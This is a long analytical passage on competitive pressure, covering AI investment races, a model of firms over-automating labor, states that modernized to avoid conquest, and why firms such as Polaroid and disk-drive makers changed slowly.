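On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a higher risk in spending too little. If superintelligence became possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important new technology. On Meta's earnings call that October, he added that if progress were slower, Meta could use the extra computing power in its existing business, and at worst it would slow new construction while it grew into what it had built.

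Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, had made the same argument on an earnings call in July 2024. He called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, and he too said the company would find other uses for any spare infrastructure. Both men were claiming that being late would hurt their companies a lot and that building too early would hurt them little. Preemption beats waiting when both claims are true. The second claim is weaker for computer chips than for land and power connections, because chips become obsolete within a few years.

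In his April 2025 letter to shareholders, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, instead cited demand unlike anything the company had seen before, which would justify building quickly even without rivals. All these statements were also meant to reassure investors about enormous spending, so they are better evidence of what executives think will persuade shareholders than of what drove the decisions.

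### The AI Layoff Trap

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would follow Block in cutting staff to save on labor. A company that does this may gain no lead over its rivals, and it may know that widespread layoffs will hurt its own sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this case in *The AI Layoff Trap*, where all the firms foresee the damage and automate anyway.

The model has *N* identical firms in one industry. They choose once, at the same time, what share of their tasks to give to AI. A human costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Workers who lose their jobs recover a fraction *η* of their pay from new work or benefits, and workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income in the industry. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

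*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.

Competition divides the remaining sales equally among the firms. Tasks also become harder to automate as a firm goes further, at a rate *k*. If a firm automates a share *α* of its tasks and the industry average is *ᾱ*, its profit per task changes by

*sα* − *ℓᾱ* − *kα*²/2.

A firm's own choice makes up only 1/*N* of the average, so it gains most by automating (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks. The firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k* of its tasks.

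Suppose there are four firms, and a task costs 10 if a human does it and 5 if AI does. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 20 percent of lost pay, so *ℓ* is 4, and *k* is 10. Each firm then automates 40 percent of its tasks, and its profit falls by 0.4 per task. If they all stopped at 10 percent, profit would rise by 0.05 per task. Workers would be better off too, so both they and the owners would gain from automating less.

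As in the simpler two-firm version, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Foresight therefore neither restrains automation here nor speeds it up, although it would speed it up in a preemption race.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then test remedies. With the same numbers, their formulas give:

| Remedy | Share firms automate | Share that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% |
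| Universal basic income | 40% | 10% |
| Tax on profits | 40% | 10% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 38% | 10% |
| Retraining raises recovered pay from 20% to 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Two of the four firms act together | 30% for the pair, 40% for the others | 10% |
| Tax of 3 per automated task | 10% | 10% |

A basic income gives every firm more customers but doesn't change what it gains by automating one more task. A tax on profits doesn't either, since it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm chooses. Profit sharing returns some of the savings to people who spend them in the industry, but no firm would offer it voluntarily, because its rivals would get most of the extra sales. Retraining increases automation while making it less harmful, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 15.

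An agreement among all four firms would solve the problem if they kept it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt they would, because each firm would gain by cheating, its rivals could not easily see how much work it had automated, and punishing it later would not undo its investment. A tax avoids these difficulties because the government can demand records and change what every firm gains from automating. The right rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost sales that falls on other firms, or 3 in the example. If the revenue paid for successful retraining, the rate could fall over time. But a tax in only one country might send the automated work abroad.

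Better AI widens the gap. If AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm hopes to take market share by automating more than its rivals, but they all expand together, so none gains share. Customers benefit from lower prices, but the model's measure of welfare doesn't count that benefit. Falling wages and spending by owners narrow the gap but don't close it.

The prospect of automation can keep a new firm out of a market. Suppose the difficulty of automating further disappears, and automating a task saves a firm 3 (*s*) but causes a total loss of 7 (*ℓ*), shared equally among the firms. Two firms would each bear 3.5 of that loss, which is more than the saving, so they keep their staff. With a third firm, each would bear only about 2.3, and all three would automate everything. A newcomer that foresees this may stay out because it could not recover its entry costs. The first two firms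 then keep their workers and their market power.

The model assumes that spending in the industry depends only on incomes, but in many markets lower prices would also increase spending. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which firms can grow when their prices fall. With AI doing about a third of the work, it increased unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when a 1 percent price cut raised sales by 1.5 percent, but by only 0.7 points when the same cut raised sales by 4 percent. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) finds that other sources of demand offset most of the demand lost from exposed workers, and that modest changes in its assumptions turn the net loss into a gain. The trap may therefore exist in some industries but not others.

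*The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds the possibility that a firm's automation makes its own former workers harder to re-employ. If all firms are alike, this changes neither the amount of automation nor the right tax, but if some firms automate more than others, the total loss is larger.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their model identifies a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the sign of such a crisis, since a technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They expect this pattern first in industries with many competing firms and capable AI, such as customer support, and not among the dominant technology companies.

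The choice of remedy also depends on whether automating is a firm's best choice whatever others do. In the trap it is, so the tax has to continue as long as displaced workers lose income. In Banerjee and Wang's model, firms do better with human teams when enough others keep theirs, so a temporary transfer is enough. Automated firms would pay those that retain teams, much as carmakers in California that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. Once the teams were back, the payments would stop, and firms would keep their staff because doing so was more profitable. But the recovery would also depend on owners expecting it, since some might go on automating if they thought others would.

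## States that reformed to avoid conquest

A state that falls behind its rivals can lose territory or disappear. Rulers who saw this danger often copied stronger rivals' institutions to avoid conquest or domination, which historians call defensive modernization. Few of these rulers set out to change their societies. Most wanted a better army, then found that building one required many other changes.

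### From a lost battle to a new society

On October 14, 1806, Napoleon's forces beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt, and Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace settlement. King Frederick William III appointed a commission of officers to find out what had gone wrong. According to Deborah Avant's *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies* (2000), they concluded that Prussia had relied heavily on foreign mercenaries, while France had citizens fighting for their own country. The officers thought that Prussians would fight for theirs only if they had a stake in the state, so they allied with civilians who wanted to abolish serfdom, let towns govern themselves and eventually create some form of national representation. By 1813, when Prussia rose against France, the government had ended hereditary serfdom, stopped recruiting foreigners and made military service a universal duty.

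Other states went through similar steps. After a defeat, either their own or a neighbor's, rulers hired foreign officers to train their troops. A larger army cost more, so rulers surveyed land and sent salaried officials to collect taxes that local lords had kept. They also needed schools to teach officers to read maps and manuals, and arsenals if they didn't want to depend on foreign guns.

People trained in these schools and armies often turned against the rulers who had founded them. Ottoman officers with a modern military education forced the sultan to restore a constitution in 1908. Soldiers in China's new army began the mutiny that brought down the dynasty in 1911–12. In 1932, a group of officers and officials, several of them educated in Europe, ended Siam's absolute monarchy.

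| State | What its rulers saw | Main reforms | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | Defeat by France, 1806 | End of serfdom, 1807; universal service, 1813–14 | Victory over Napoleon, 1813–15 |
| Egypt | French invasion, 1798 | Peasant conscription and state monopolies, 1820s | Limits on the army, 1841; British occupation, 1882 |
| Ottoman Empire | Defeats by Russia from the 1770s | New army, 1826; legal and tax reforms, 1839–76 | Default on debt, 1875; end of the empire, 1922 |
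| Qing China | Opium Wars, 1839–42 and 1856–60 | Arsenals and shipyards, 1861–95; wider reforms from 1901 | Defeat by Japan, 1895; fall of the dynasty, 1912 |
| Japan | China's defeat, 1842; American warships, 1853 | End of feudal domains, 1871; schools, conscription and land tax, 1872–73 | Victory over China, 1895, and Russia, 1905 |
| Siam | British and French conquests of its neighbors | Central control of the provinces, 1890s; conscription, 1905 | Independence, with large losses of territory |

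### Why armies came to look alike

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states alike, as it does firms. No world government protects states, so each has to protect itself. If one finds a better way to raise an army, the others copy it or fall behind. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) quotes the political scientist Barry Posen on this point: "Those who fail to imitate are unlikely to survive." The theory includes both adaptation, in which rulers copy what works, and selection against those who don't.

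João Resende-Santos's *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007) used this theory to explain which armies states copied. Prussia borrowed from France after 1806, and France borrowed from Prussia after losing to it in 1870–71. South American governments had admired the French army until that war. According to a review by Andrew Kirkendall, quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), Prussia's success on the battlefield made Argentina, Brazil and Chile want to imitate its army. They had already modeled their navies on Britain's.

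They copied Germany because of its victory, but threats from neighbors did more to determine when they reformed. Chile began in 1885, soon after a war with Peru and Bolivia, because it still had enemies on its borders. Argentina kept its old army for about another decade, although its economy was among the fastest-growing in the world and it could have paid for a new one. In the 1890s, Argentine writers warned of Chile's military lead, and Argentina hired German instructors too, in response to Chile's existing strength rather than a forecast of its future strength.

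Avant doubts that rulers knew which features of a successful army had made it win. The Prussians lost at Auerstedt despite outnumbering the French by almost two to one. Their commander was incompetent, princes insisted on separate commands, and the king refused to use spies. Better generals and a smaller professional army might have solved these problems, as conservative officers argued, and Britain fought well against Napoleon with many foreign soldiers. But the reformers had a plan ready before the defeat, and they persuaded the king that citizen soldiers explained the French victories. When Prussia went on to win with a citizen army, other countries drew the same lesson. By the 1870s, British reformers were debating only how to adapt the model.

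Managers similarly copy admired companies without knowing what made them succeed. Such copying among states also weakens Waltz's claim that competition selects the most efficient practice. If every major state adopts a citizen army because of one reading of a battle, nobody finds out how a good professional army would have done against one.

States may also copy each other without much danger of conquest. Huang and Kang, in *State Formation through Emulation* (2022), argue that Korea and Japan built states on the Chinese model between the fifth and eighth centuries even though they faced no regular threats to their existence. States that are threatened may copy only in part. Taliaferro, in *State building for future wars* (2006), points out that states often copy leading powers late and unevenly, and says that explaining this requires considering how well a government can extract resources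 from its society. Chile's army looked Prussian on parade, but Sater and Herwig, in *The grand illusion* (1999), found that its soldiers were badly fed and equipped and that corruption was widespread.

### Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Siam

Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt for the Ottoman sultan from 1805, had seen what a European army could do when the French invaded in 1798. He killed the leaders of the Mamluks, the old military caste, in 1811, and in the 1820s he began conscripting peasants and hiring French officers to train them. To pay for the army, he bought crops such as cotton at fixed low prices and sold them abroad at a profit. He also built textile mills, arsenals and a medical school, and sent students to Paris.

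By the 1830s Muhammad Ali had more than 100,000 soldiers and had twice beaten the sultan's armies. This alarmed Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia, which intervened to keep the Ottoman Empire from collapsing. Although he had copied the European powers, he could not resist the four of them together. The settlement of 1841 let his family inherit Egypt but capped the army at 18,000 men. A British trade treaty with the sultan had already outlawed monopolies like his. Many of his factories closed because they had a much smaller army to supply.

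The Ottoman sultans had to overcome their own soldiers before they could reform the army. Selim III created a European-style army in the 1790s, but the Janissaries, the old infantry, deposed him in 1807. Mahmud II waited until he had loyal artillery, destroyed the Janissaries in 1826 and built a new army. From 1839, his successors promised equal treatment under the law, regular taxes and fixed terms of conscription. They borrowed heavily, defaulted in 1875, and from 1881 had to let foreign creditors collect some of the empire's taxes. Reform probably helped the empire last until 1922, but it never caught up with the European powers.

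Siam, now Thailand, had watched Britain defeat Burma and China before signing an 1855 treaty with Britain that limited Siam's tariffs and exempted British subjects from its courts. King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, gradually abolished slavery and replaced hereditary provincial rulers with salaried officials. His army could not have stopped a European one, and in 1893, after French gunboats forced their way to Bangkok, Siam gave up its lands east of the Mekong. It later ceded more land to France and Britain but kept its independence.

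Attempts at reform were common. Pseudoerasmus' *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* (2014) names Ottoman, Egyptian, Iranian and Chinese rulers who tried to modernize, but notes that only Japan transformed its institutions and achieved sustained growth.

### Japan's two centuries of seclusion

Japan had earlier avoided this competition. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603, feared foreign influence. In the 1630s they banned Japanese ships from going abroad and enforced a ban on Christianity. Until the 1850s, only Chinese and Dutch ships could trade at Nagasaki, the one major port open to foreigners. The shogunate also controlled relations among some 260 domains, whose lords had their own armies and taxes but no longer fought each other.

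In *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018) say the shoguns could enforce seclusion fairly easily because foreign threats were weak. The policy therefore shows that a state can stay out of military competition for a long time, but not that it can do so against a determined, stronger rival. Seclusion also left Japan more vulnerable when such a rival arrived, because Japan's weapons had changed little while Europe's had improved.

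The shogunate had some warning. After Britain defeated China in 1842, the shogunate relaxed an order to fire on foreign ships, but when the Dutch king wrote in 1844 to recommend opening the country, it declined. In 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry brought American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open up or risk war. The shogunate gave way and over the next few years signed treaties that took away its control of tariffs and let foreigners live under their own laws.

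Several domains then spent heavily on cannon, rifles and training, and ran into financial trouble. Two of them, Satsuma and Choshu, learned how far behind they were when Western warships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864. The shogunate was also reforming, with a program similar to the one the next government would carry out. Koyama and colleagues cite the historian W. G. Beasley, who thought the shogunate's plans to centralize power in 1866–67 brought the civil war forward, because the two domains worried that they would lose their opportunity if they waited.

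Satsuma, Choshu and two other domains won in 1868 and restored power to the emperor in name. The period that followed is called Meiji, after his reign name. The Japanese state had adapted partly by replacing its rulers.

### Why Japan changed faster than China

Japan reformed more of its institutions than China did, although China seemed better placed to reform. The Qing dynasty had a central bureaucracy that chose its officials by examination, while Japan had no national army or treasury. In 1871 Japan abolished the domains, and within two years it introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a national land tax. China's Self-Strengthening movement, which began in 1861, built arsenals, shipyards, language schools and a modern navy but left most other institutions unchanged.

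Koyama and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the two countries and where their threats came from. China's most dangerous enemies had always come from the northern steppe, so the dynasty kept its capital and much of its administration in the north. After 1842 it also had to defend the southern coast, while Russia pressed on the land frontier. In 1874, senior officials debated which frontier should take priority.

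Their model treats each country as a line, with Japan 2 units long and China 18. Each unit pays 10 in taxes. An enemy at each end has strength 5 at the border and loses 4 for every unit it advances. A government's strength falls by 8 with each unit of distance from its base. Each government costs 10 to run, plus a tenth of the square of its strength at the base. If an unprotected stretch is longer than 0.4 units, the people there revolt.

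A government therefore has to stop each enemy 0.4 units inside the border, where the enemy's strength is 3.4. Two governments can each put a base at that point and build a strength of 3.4, at a combined cost of about 22. One government has to reach both points from the middle of the country. In Japan the middle is only 0.6 units from each, so a strength of 8.2 is enough. In China it is 8.6 units away, and the government needs a strength of 72.2:

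| | Taxes | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, two governments | 20 | 22 | −2 |
| Japan, one government | 20 | 17 | 3 |
| China, two governments | 180 | 22 | 158 |
| China, one government | 180 | 531 | −351 |

The same threat pushes Japan to unite and China to divide. Without a threat, two governments in Japan could just cover their costs, and a single government in China would have a large surplus, which is consistent with how each country was governed before 1850.

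The model also explains why Japan went further with reform. Land surveys and new taxes leave some people worse off, and they resist, so a government has to be present everywhere to impose them. In the model, Japan's single government already reaches the whole country, so any gain makes reform worthwhile. China's two governments are strong only near the borders. Each collects 90 and would have to spend another 129 to cover the interior, so reform pays only if it raises taxable income about 2.4 times. In Koyama and colleagues' example, leaders are unsure whether reform will triple income or multiply it by 2.25. Those who expect the larger gain favor reform and the rest oppose it, a split similar to the one among Chinese officials.

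Koyama and colleagues chose the model's numbers to make the contrast clear, so it shows that size could have mattered but doesn't measure how much it did. Some of the history fits the model well. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 forced the Qing court to let provinces raise armies and keep the revenue from a new tax on goods in transit, and provincial officials built the most important arsenals and shipyards. In Japan, by contrast, prefectures had to hand their surpluses to the finance ministry from 1876.

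Both China and Japan faced public hostility to reform. Chinese officials tore down the country's first working railway in 1877, partly because of a crowd's anger. In Japan, some peasants believed the government was sending their blood to foreigners through telegraph wires, and as many as 100,000 farmers joined a single uprising. The Japanese government crushed the revolts and often executed their leaders, but it also cut the land tax from 3 to 2.5 percent of land value in 1877 and compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880. The Qing court more often gave in or paid compensation after a riot.

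Haym and Motin offer another explanation. China had dominated its region for centuries, so its elites trusted methods that had always worked. China had long overshadowed Japan, and Japan's leaders were quicker to accept that they were weak. This explains why Chinese officials disagreed about whether to reform at all, while the Japanese argued mainly about how. It also fits the change of mood after 1895, when China lost a war to Japan, which it had considered inferior. Officials already knew China's size, but they learned from the defeat what reform could achieve. The two explanations are compatible, since Chinese leaders needed to be sure of the gain from reform, and past success may have made them underestimate it.

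Japan may also have had a head start on China. Before 1850, Japan's many small governments already taxed more and provided more public goods than China's government did (Sng and Moriguchi 2014, *Asia's Little Divergence*). In *Averting a Great Divergence*, Peer Vries emphasizes that the Japanese state wanted to develop the country. A reviewer of the book objected that individual officials elsewhere wanted the same, including Li Hongzhang, a leader of China's Self-Strengthening movement.

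The Qing court was also cautious because it feared for its own survival as well as China's, and reforms that helped one could endanger the other. A province strong enough to carry out reforms might also be strong enough to leave. After 1901, the court finally announced Japanese-style reforms and allowed provincial assemblies, and in 1911 those assemblies helped lead their provinces to independence.

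### What the reformers kept

The men who took power in Japan in 1868 were mostly samurai, members of the hereditary warrior class. Within a decade they had abolished that class's privileges. Conscription ended its monopoly on fighting in 1873, and in 1876 the government banned most samurai from wearing swords and turned their stipends into bonds that were usually worth less. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year, and an army made up largely of conscripted commoners defeated them.

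The leaders did well, and Japan kept its independence. Men from Satsuma and Choshu dominated the government for decades. They had fought the civil war under the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians," and afterward they kept the emperor but gave up on expelling foreigners. Reform served a samurai of 1853 well if he had wanted to protect Japan or the emperor, but not if he had wanted to protect the samurai way of life, which the reformers ended just as a foreign conqueror might have.

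Chinese reformers hoped to avoid such a choice. In 1898 the official Zhang Zhidong popularized their formula of Chinese learning for the foundation and Western learning for practical use. Japanese thinkers had a similar slogan about Eastern ethics and Western science. The combination was harder in China because the state chose its officials by testing them on the Confucian classics, which gave ambitious young men little reason to study engineering. The court abolished the examinations in 1905, and the monarchy lasted only seven more years. Japan's emperor had held little real power for centuries, so reformers could create almost any institutions in his name.

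### Did competition weaken kings and empower citizens?

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks competition between states produced democracy. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that countries that educated their people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. He said rulers treated people well "because they've needed us," and that AI could end that need. He also asked how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with a small share of the wealth. Duvenaud calls himself an amateur in these subjects and wants historians to improve on his account.

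The nineteenth-century reforms support his point about education better than his point about power. Prussia decreed compulsory schooling in 1763 but had no elected national assembly until 1848. Japan made schooling compulsory in 1872, but only about 1 percent of its people could vote in its first national election, in 1890. Adult men did not all have the vote until 1925. Both governments had literate soldiers and workers long before they gave them much say in politics.

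Prussia shows why military reform can last without political reform. The reformers argued that men with a duty to fight should have a right to share in politics. The king supported them while he needed their help against Napoleon, but conservatives regained influence after the victory, and the war minister, Hermann von Boyen, resigned in 1819. The citizen army remained, but the king never granted the constitution he had promised. Once the army existed, its officers had an interest in keeping it, but nobody with comparable power had an interest in the constitution.

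Military competition also did not generally turn kings into figureheads. Chulalongkorn took power from provincial lords and noble families, and left Siam's monarchy stronger. Muhammad Ali founded a dynasty. Britain's kings did lose most of their power, but Parliament took it long before the country had a citizen army. Avant explains that Parliament resisted such an army because it feared the crown would use it, and allowed major reforms in the 1870s only when these also ended royal control of the army. The kings had lost power largely because they needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes for their wars. That supports Duvenaud's idea that rulers concede power to those they need, although for a long time they needed wealthy taxpayers rather than ordinary citizens.

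Historians and economists have proposed other causes. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution, a domestic threat rather than a foreign one. Avant gives more weight to Enlightenment ideas about citizens' rights, which French and Prussian reformers held before military defeat gave them a chance to act. The World Wars fit Duvenaud's account better. Britain, for example, gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, after a war that had depended on both. But the Soviet Union also educated, conscripted and employed its whole population without letting people choose their rulers. People can bargain with a state that needs them, but what they gain depends on whether they can organize.

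### Reformers that fell and buffers that survived

Reform can look like a more reliable defense than it was, because successful reformers are easier to study than states that no longer exist. Korea abolished slavery and its old class distinctions in 1894, but Japan still annexed it in 1910. Koyama and colleagues think small states such as Korea and Vietnam lacked the resources to resist however they organized themselves, while the largest empires found reform too costly. In their view, medium-sized states like Japan therefore had the best chance. But Siam survived with fewer people than either Korea or Vietnam.

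Siam's position between British Burma and French Indochina probably helped it as much as its reforms did. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to keep their troops out of its central river valley. But Fazal finds in *State Death* that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are the most likely to disappear, because each rival fears that the other will take them first. They survive only in rare cases when something limits the rivals' resources or incentives to conquer them. Reform may still have helped Siam by giving it clear borders and a government that could keep agreements, which left its neighbors with fewer excuses to intervene.

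Reform can also be dangerous, because a neighbor that expects a weak state to become strong has a reason to attack while it can still win. In May 1791, Poland adopted a constitution that strengthened its government and ended the rule that let a single member of parliament block any law. Russia invaded the next year, before the new government could build a large army, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves. Japan had more time to reform, partly because Western governments mainly wanted trade from it.

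Fazal finds that states have rarely disappeared since 1945, and credits changing norms about conquest. Douglas Lemke collected data going back to 1810 on groups that controlled territory, including many that most histories leave out because they were never recognized as states. According to a book note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he finds that conflict often strengthened these groups but that defeat made them more likely to die, as Waltz's theory would suggest. Their death rate also seems to have fallen after 1945, which PRIO considers more consistent with shared rules than with pure competition. Under such rules, a weak government can survive without copying the strongest army.

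## Principals who see the threat and do not change

Rulers in China and the Ottoman Empire watched stronger rivals approach for decades and still reformed too little to keep up, and companies do the same. Some cannot change in time because their organization is hard to alter or because altering it is as dangerous as the threat. Others could change but prefer not to, and some of them have done well for generations.

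### Why reliable organizations change slowly

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that competition itself produces organizations that are slow to change. Customers, lenders and courts prefer organizations that are reliable, meaning they deliver the same quality every time, and accountable, meaning they can explain how they reached a decision. A hospital or an accounting firm can do this only if its staff work in much the same way from year to year, which takes fixed routines and settled lines of authority. These also make the organization hard to change. Unreliable organizations fail more often, so most of the survivors are slow to change.

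Hannan and Freeman used "inertia" to mean that an organization changes more slowly than its surroundings, so a firm could be quick enough for one industry and too slow for another. They also thought some changes were much riskier than others. An accounting firm can replace its software without much danger. But if it changes its purpose, its chain of command, its basic technology or the kind of client it serves, it becomes more like a new firm, and new firms fail more often than old ones because their routines are untested and their staff don't yet know their jobs.

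An owner can therefore be right to see a threat and do nothing. Suppose an established firm has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, which rises to 10 percent if a new kind of rival arrives. Reorganizing protects the firm from the rival, but its chance of failing is 20 percent a year for the two years this takes. The firm's chances of surviving ten years are:

| | Rival arrives | Rival does not arrive |
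|---|---|---|
| Firm reorganizes | 54% | 54% |
| Firm stays as it is | 35% | 82% |

Reorganizing is the better choice only if the rival is at least 58 percent likely to arrive. An owner who puts the chance at 50 percent does better not to reorganize, although people will say she failed to see the threat if the rival then ruins her. Acting on every warning is worse, because each reorganization cuts the firm's chance of survival by a third. After three false alarms, the firm has only 30 percent of the chance it would otherwise have had.

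Owners lose less by attempting a reorganization when they can predict its effects. Selection should therefore favor slowness to change most strongly in complicated organizations, where nobody can predict what a change will disrupt.

Evidence on the danger of change is mixed. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found in *Resetting the Clock* (1993) that Finnish newspapers were more likely to close soon after a major change, and that the danger then faded. But Heather Haveman's 1992 study of California savings and loans found that change could help after new laws and high interest rates had disrupted the industry, especially when lenders moved into markets close to their old business.

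### Polaroid's digital cameras

Polaroid, which dominated instant photography, saw digital cameras coming and spent heavily on them. It applied for patents on an electronic camera in 1980 and worked through the decade expecting consumers to buy such cameras one day, according to The National's *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*. By 1989 digital imaging took up more than 40 percent of its research budget.

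Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, attribute this effort's failure to what Polaroid's managers believed. The company had always made its money on film, as a razor company does on blades, and senior managers expected any new product to work the same way, but a digital camera needs no film. Polaroid's engineers had a working high-resolution prototype by 1992, but managers were reluctant to back a product that would earn money only once, when the customer bought it.

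Polaroid's digital camera went on sale in 1996 for roughly $3,000 to $5,000, when dozens of competitors were already in the market. According to Davies in *Polaroid*, a lecture for a course at MIT, the company still got more than 90 percent of its revenue from established products in 1997 and had lost at least $120 million on digital imaging. It filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

Polaroid's managers were right about the technology but misjudged how companies would make money from it. Their belief in film was hard to question because it had been correct for forty years. It hindered sales more than research, since the company trusted that long, expensive research projects would create their own markets.

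A better forecast might not have saved Polaroid, though, because a company can foresee the end of its main source of profit without having anything equally profitable to move into. Its rival Kodak invested billions in new businesses, including digital photography, and led the American market for digital cameras in the mid-2000s, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Digital cameras had never been as profitable as film, and phones were already replacing them. Vinokurova (2023) points out in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* that most accounts nevertheless blame inertia at Kodak too, and describe a company that underestimated the chance of technological change.

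### Disk drives and competition with oneself

A company that could easily adopt a new product may still hesitate because the product would take sales from its old one, which economists call cannibalization. Suppose the old product earns 10 a year, and the new one would earn 12 but reduce the old one's earnings to 3. The company would gain only 5 a year. If launching the new product costs the equivalent of 6 a year, the company should wait, while a newcomer with no old product would gain the full 12 and go ahead.

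The calculation changes if the company expects a rival to launch the new product anyway. Suppose the old product would then earn only 4. If the company also launches the new product, it earns 8 from that and 3 from the old one. The total of 11 is 7 more than it would earn otherwise, which covers the cost. An owner who foresees the rival has less reason to protect the old product, because she will lose most of its profits whatever she does.

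Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured these effects among hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998, when 3.5-inch drives replaced 5.25-inch ones. The industry had gone through several such changes to smaller disks. Only about half of the established firms adopted the next size, about two years after the newcomers. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for the old drives shrank.

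Igami estimated how much firms earned from each kind of drive and what it cost them to adopt the new one, then simulated an industry in which each established firm was split into two independent companies. One sold the old drives, and the other could launch new ones without losing sales of its own old drives. The comparison implied that cannibalization explained at least 57 percent of the gap between established firms and newcomers in adopting the new drives.

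The working version, Igami (2013), which put that figure at 51 percent, also tested two other explanations. If firms had ignored their own influence on rivals, and so had no reason to preempt them, the gap would have been 59 percent wider. Foresight made established firms adopt faster, but not fast enough to catch up with the newcomers. Adopting the new drive cost established firms less than half of what it cost a newcomer, so high costs didn't hold them back either. The two costs are not quite comparable, though, because most of the newcomers' cost was probably the cost of entering the industry.

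In the estimated model, an established firm's chance of adopting the new drive rose to 37 percent a year just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to about 1 percent. A dozen firms were already making the new drives, so one more could not expect to recover its investment. A firm that had not adopted the drive by then could foresee the competition clearly and still be right not to respond.

*Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper, finds that an entrant can choose its moment so that the established firm switches later or never. In one case the paper allows for, the entrant does this by holding back, which leaves the established firm without a pressing reason to move.

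These disk drive makers wanted as much profit as they could get and were able to change, but many judged that changing would not be profitable. Owners with other goals may decline a change even when it would be profitable.

### When one principal can hold back alone

A firm needs only a profit to survive, as Alchian argued, so an owner with profit to spare can give some of it up for another goal. How much she can give up depends on her customers. Suppose the accountant collects $3 million a year in fees and makes $300,000 in profit. Her rivals automate and cut their prices by 15 percent. If she matches them and keeps her staff, she loses $150,000 a year. If she keeps her old prices, some clients leave, and her costs fall by two-thirds of the fees they paid. She can lose 30 percent of her business before her profit is gone.

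She can therefore hold back if at least 70 percent of her clients are loyal, or if they have nowhere else to go. Some might pay more to deal with a person. But she would need fewer staff as clients left, so holding back would not save every job.

Her ownership of the firm matters as much as her clients' loyalty. Suppose automation would raise the firm's annual profit from $300,000 to $700,000, and buyers pay ten times annual profit for such firms. The firm is worth $3 million as she runs it and $7 million to a buyer who would automate it. She can refuse an offer of $5 million, but if she had sold most of the shares to investors, they would probably accept it, and the new owner would automate. A restrained company with ordinary shareholders can therefore disappear while it is still profitable.

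The owner must also be able to manage without much growth. An accounting firm of thirty people can serve its clients about as well as one of three hundred. A chipmaker whose sales don't keep up with the rising cost of its factories falls behind on quality as well as size. AI companies that make unilateral safety commitments face a similar problem, because they keep needing new money from investors.

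Finally, rivals must be unable to take what she has by force. Courts and police protect the accountant, but a state has to protect itself. Tokugawa Japan's seclusion lasted only until stronger navies arrived.

### Companies owned by foundations

Some founders in northern Europe have made their companies almost impossible to buy by giving a controlling stake to an industrial foundation, a nonprofit whose main purpose is to preserve the company. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can sell it or demand dividends from it, and its charter usually requires it to keep the company. Bosch and Rolex have owners of this kind, and in Denmark the arrangement is common enough for researchers to compare such companies with others.

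Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 other companies between 2003 and 2012. The foundation-owned companies borrowed less. Their owners' capital covered 52 percent of their assets, compared with 42 percent for the others, which gave them more protection in a bad year. They also had an estimated 30 percent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 percent for the others.

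Part of that difference is misleading, because founders typically set up a foundation when they are near retirement or in their wills, perhaps thirty years after starting the company. Companies that failed before then never became foundation-owned. But even among companies that reached age 30, about 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones were gone by 60, compared with 80 percent of the rest.

Staff seem to benefit too. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several countries, describes foundation-owned companies as responsible employers that pay well and lay off fewer people, and concludes that the model is financially sustainable if the foundation is well governed. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 points higher than conventional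 ones on environmental, social and governance measures and remained financially competitive.

It is less clear that foundations cause any of this. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that the founders who choose a foundation may be those who already take a long view, and that they may do so only for companies that can stand on their own. A foundation that won't give up control cannot raise much money by selling shares, so its company has to fund most of its growth from profits. Thomsen and colleagues therefore advise against forcing the arrangement on companies that have not chosen it. Family-owned companies also did nearly as well on some measures, and were no more likely than foundation-owned ones to close or merge after adjusting for size and profits.

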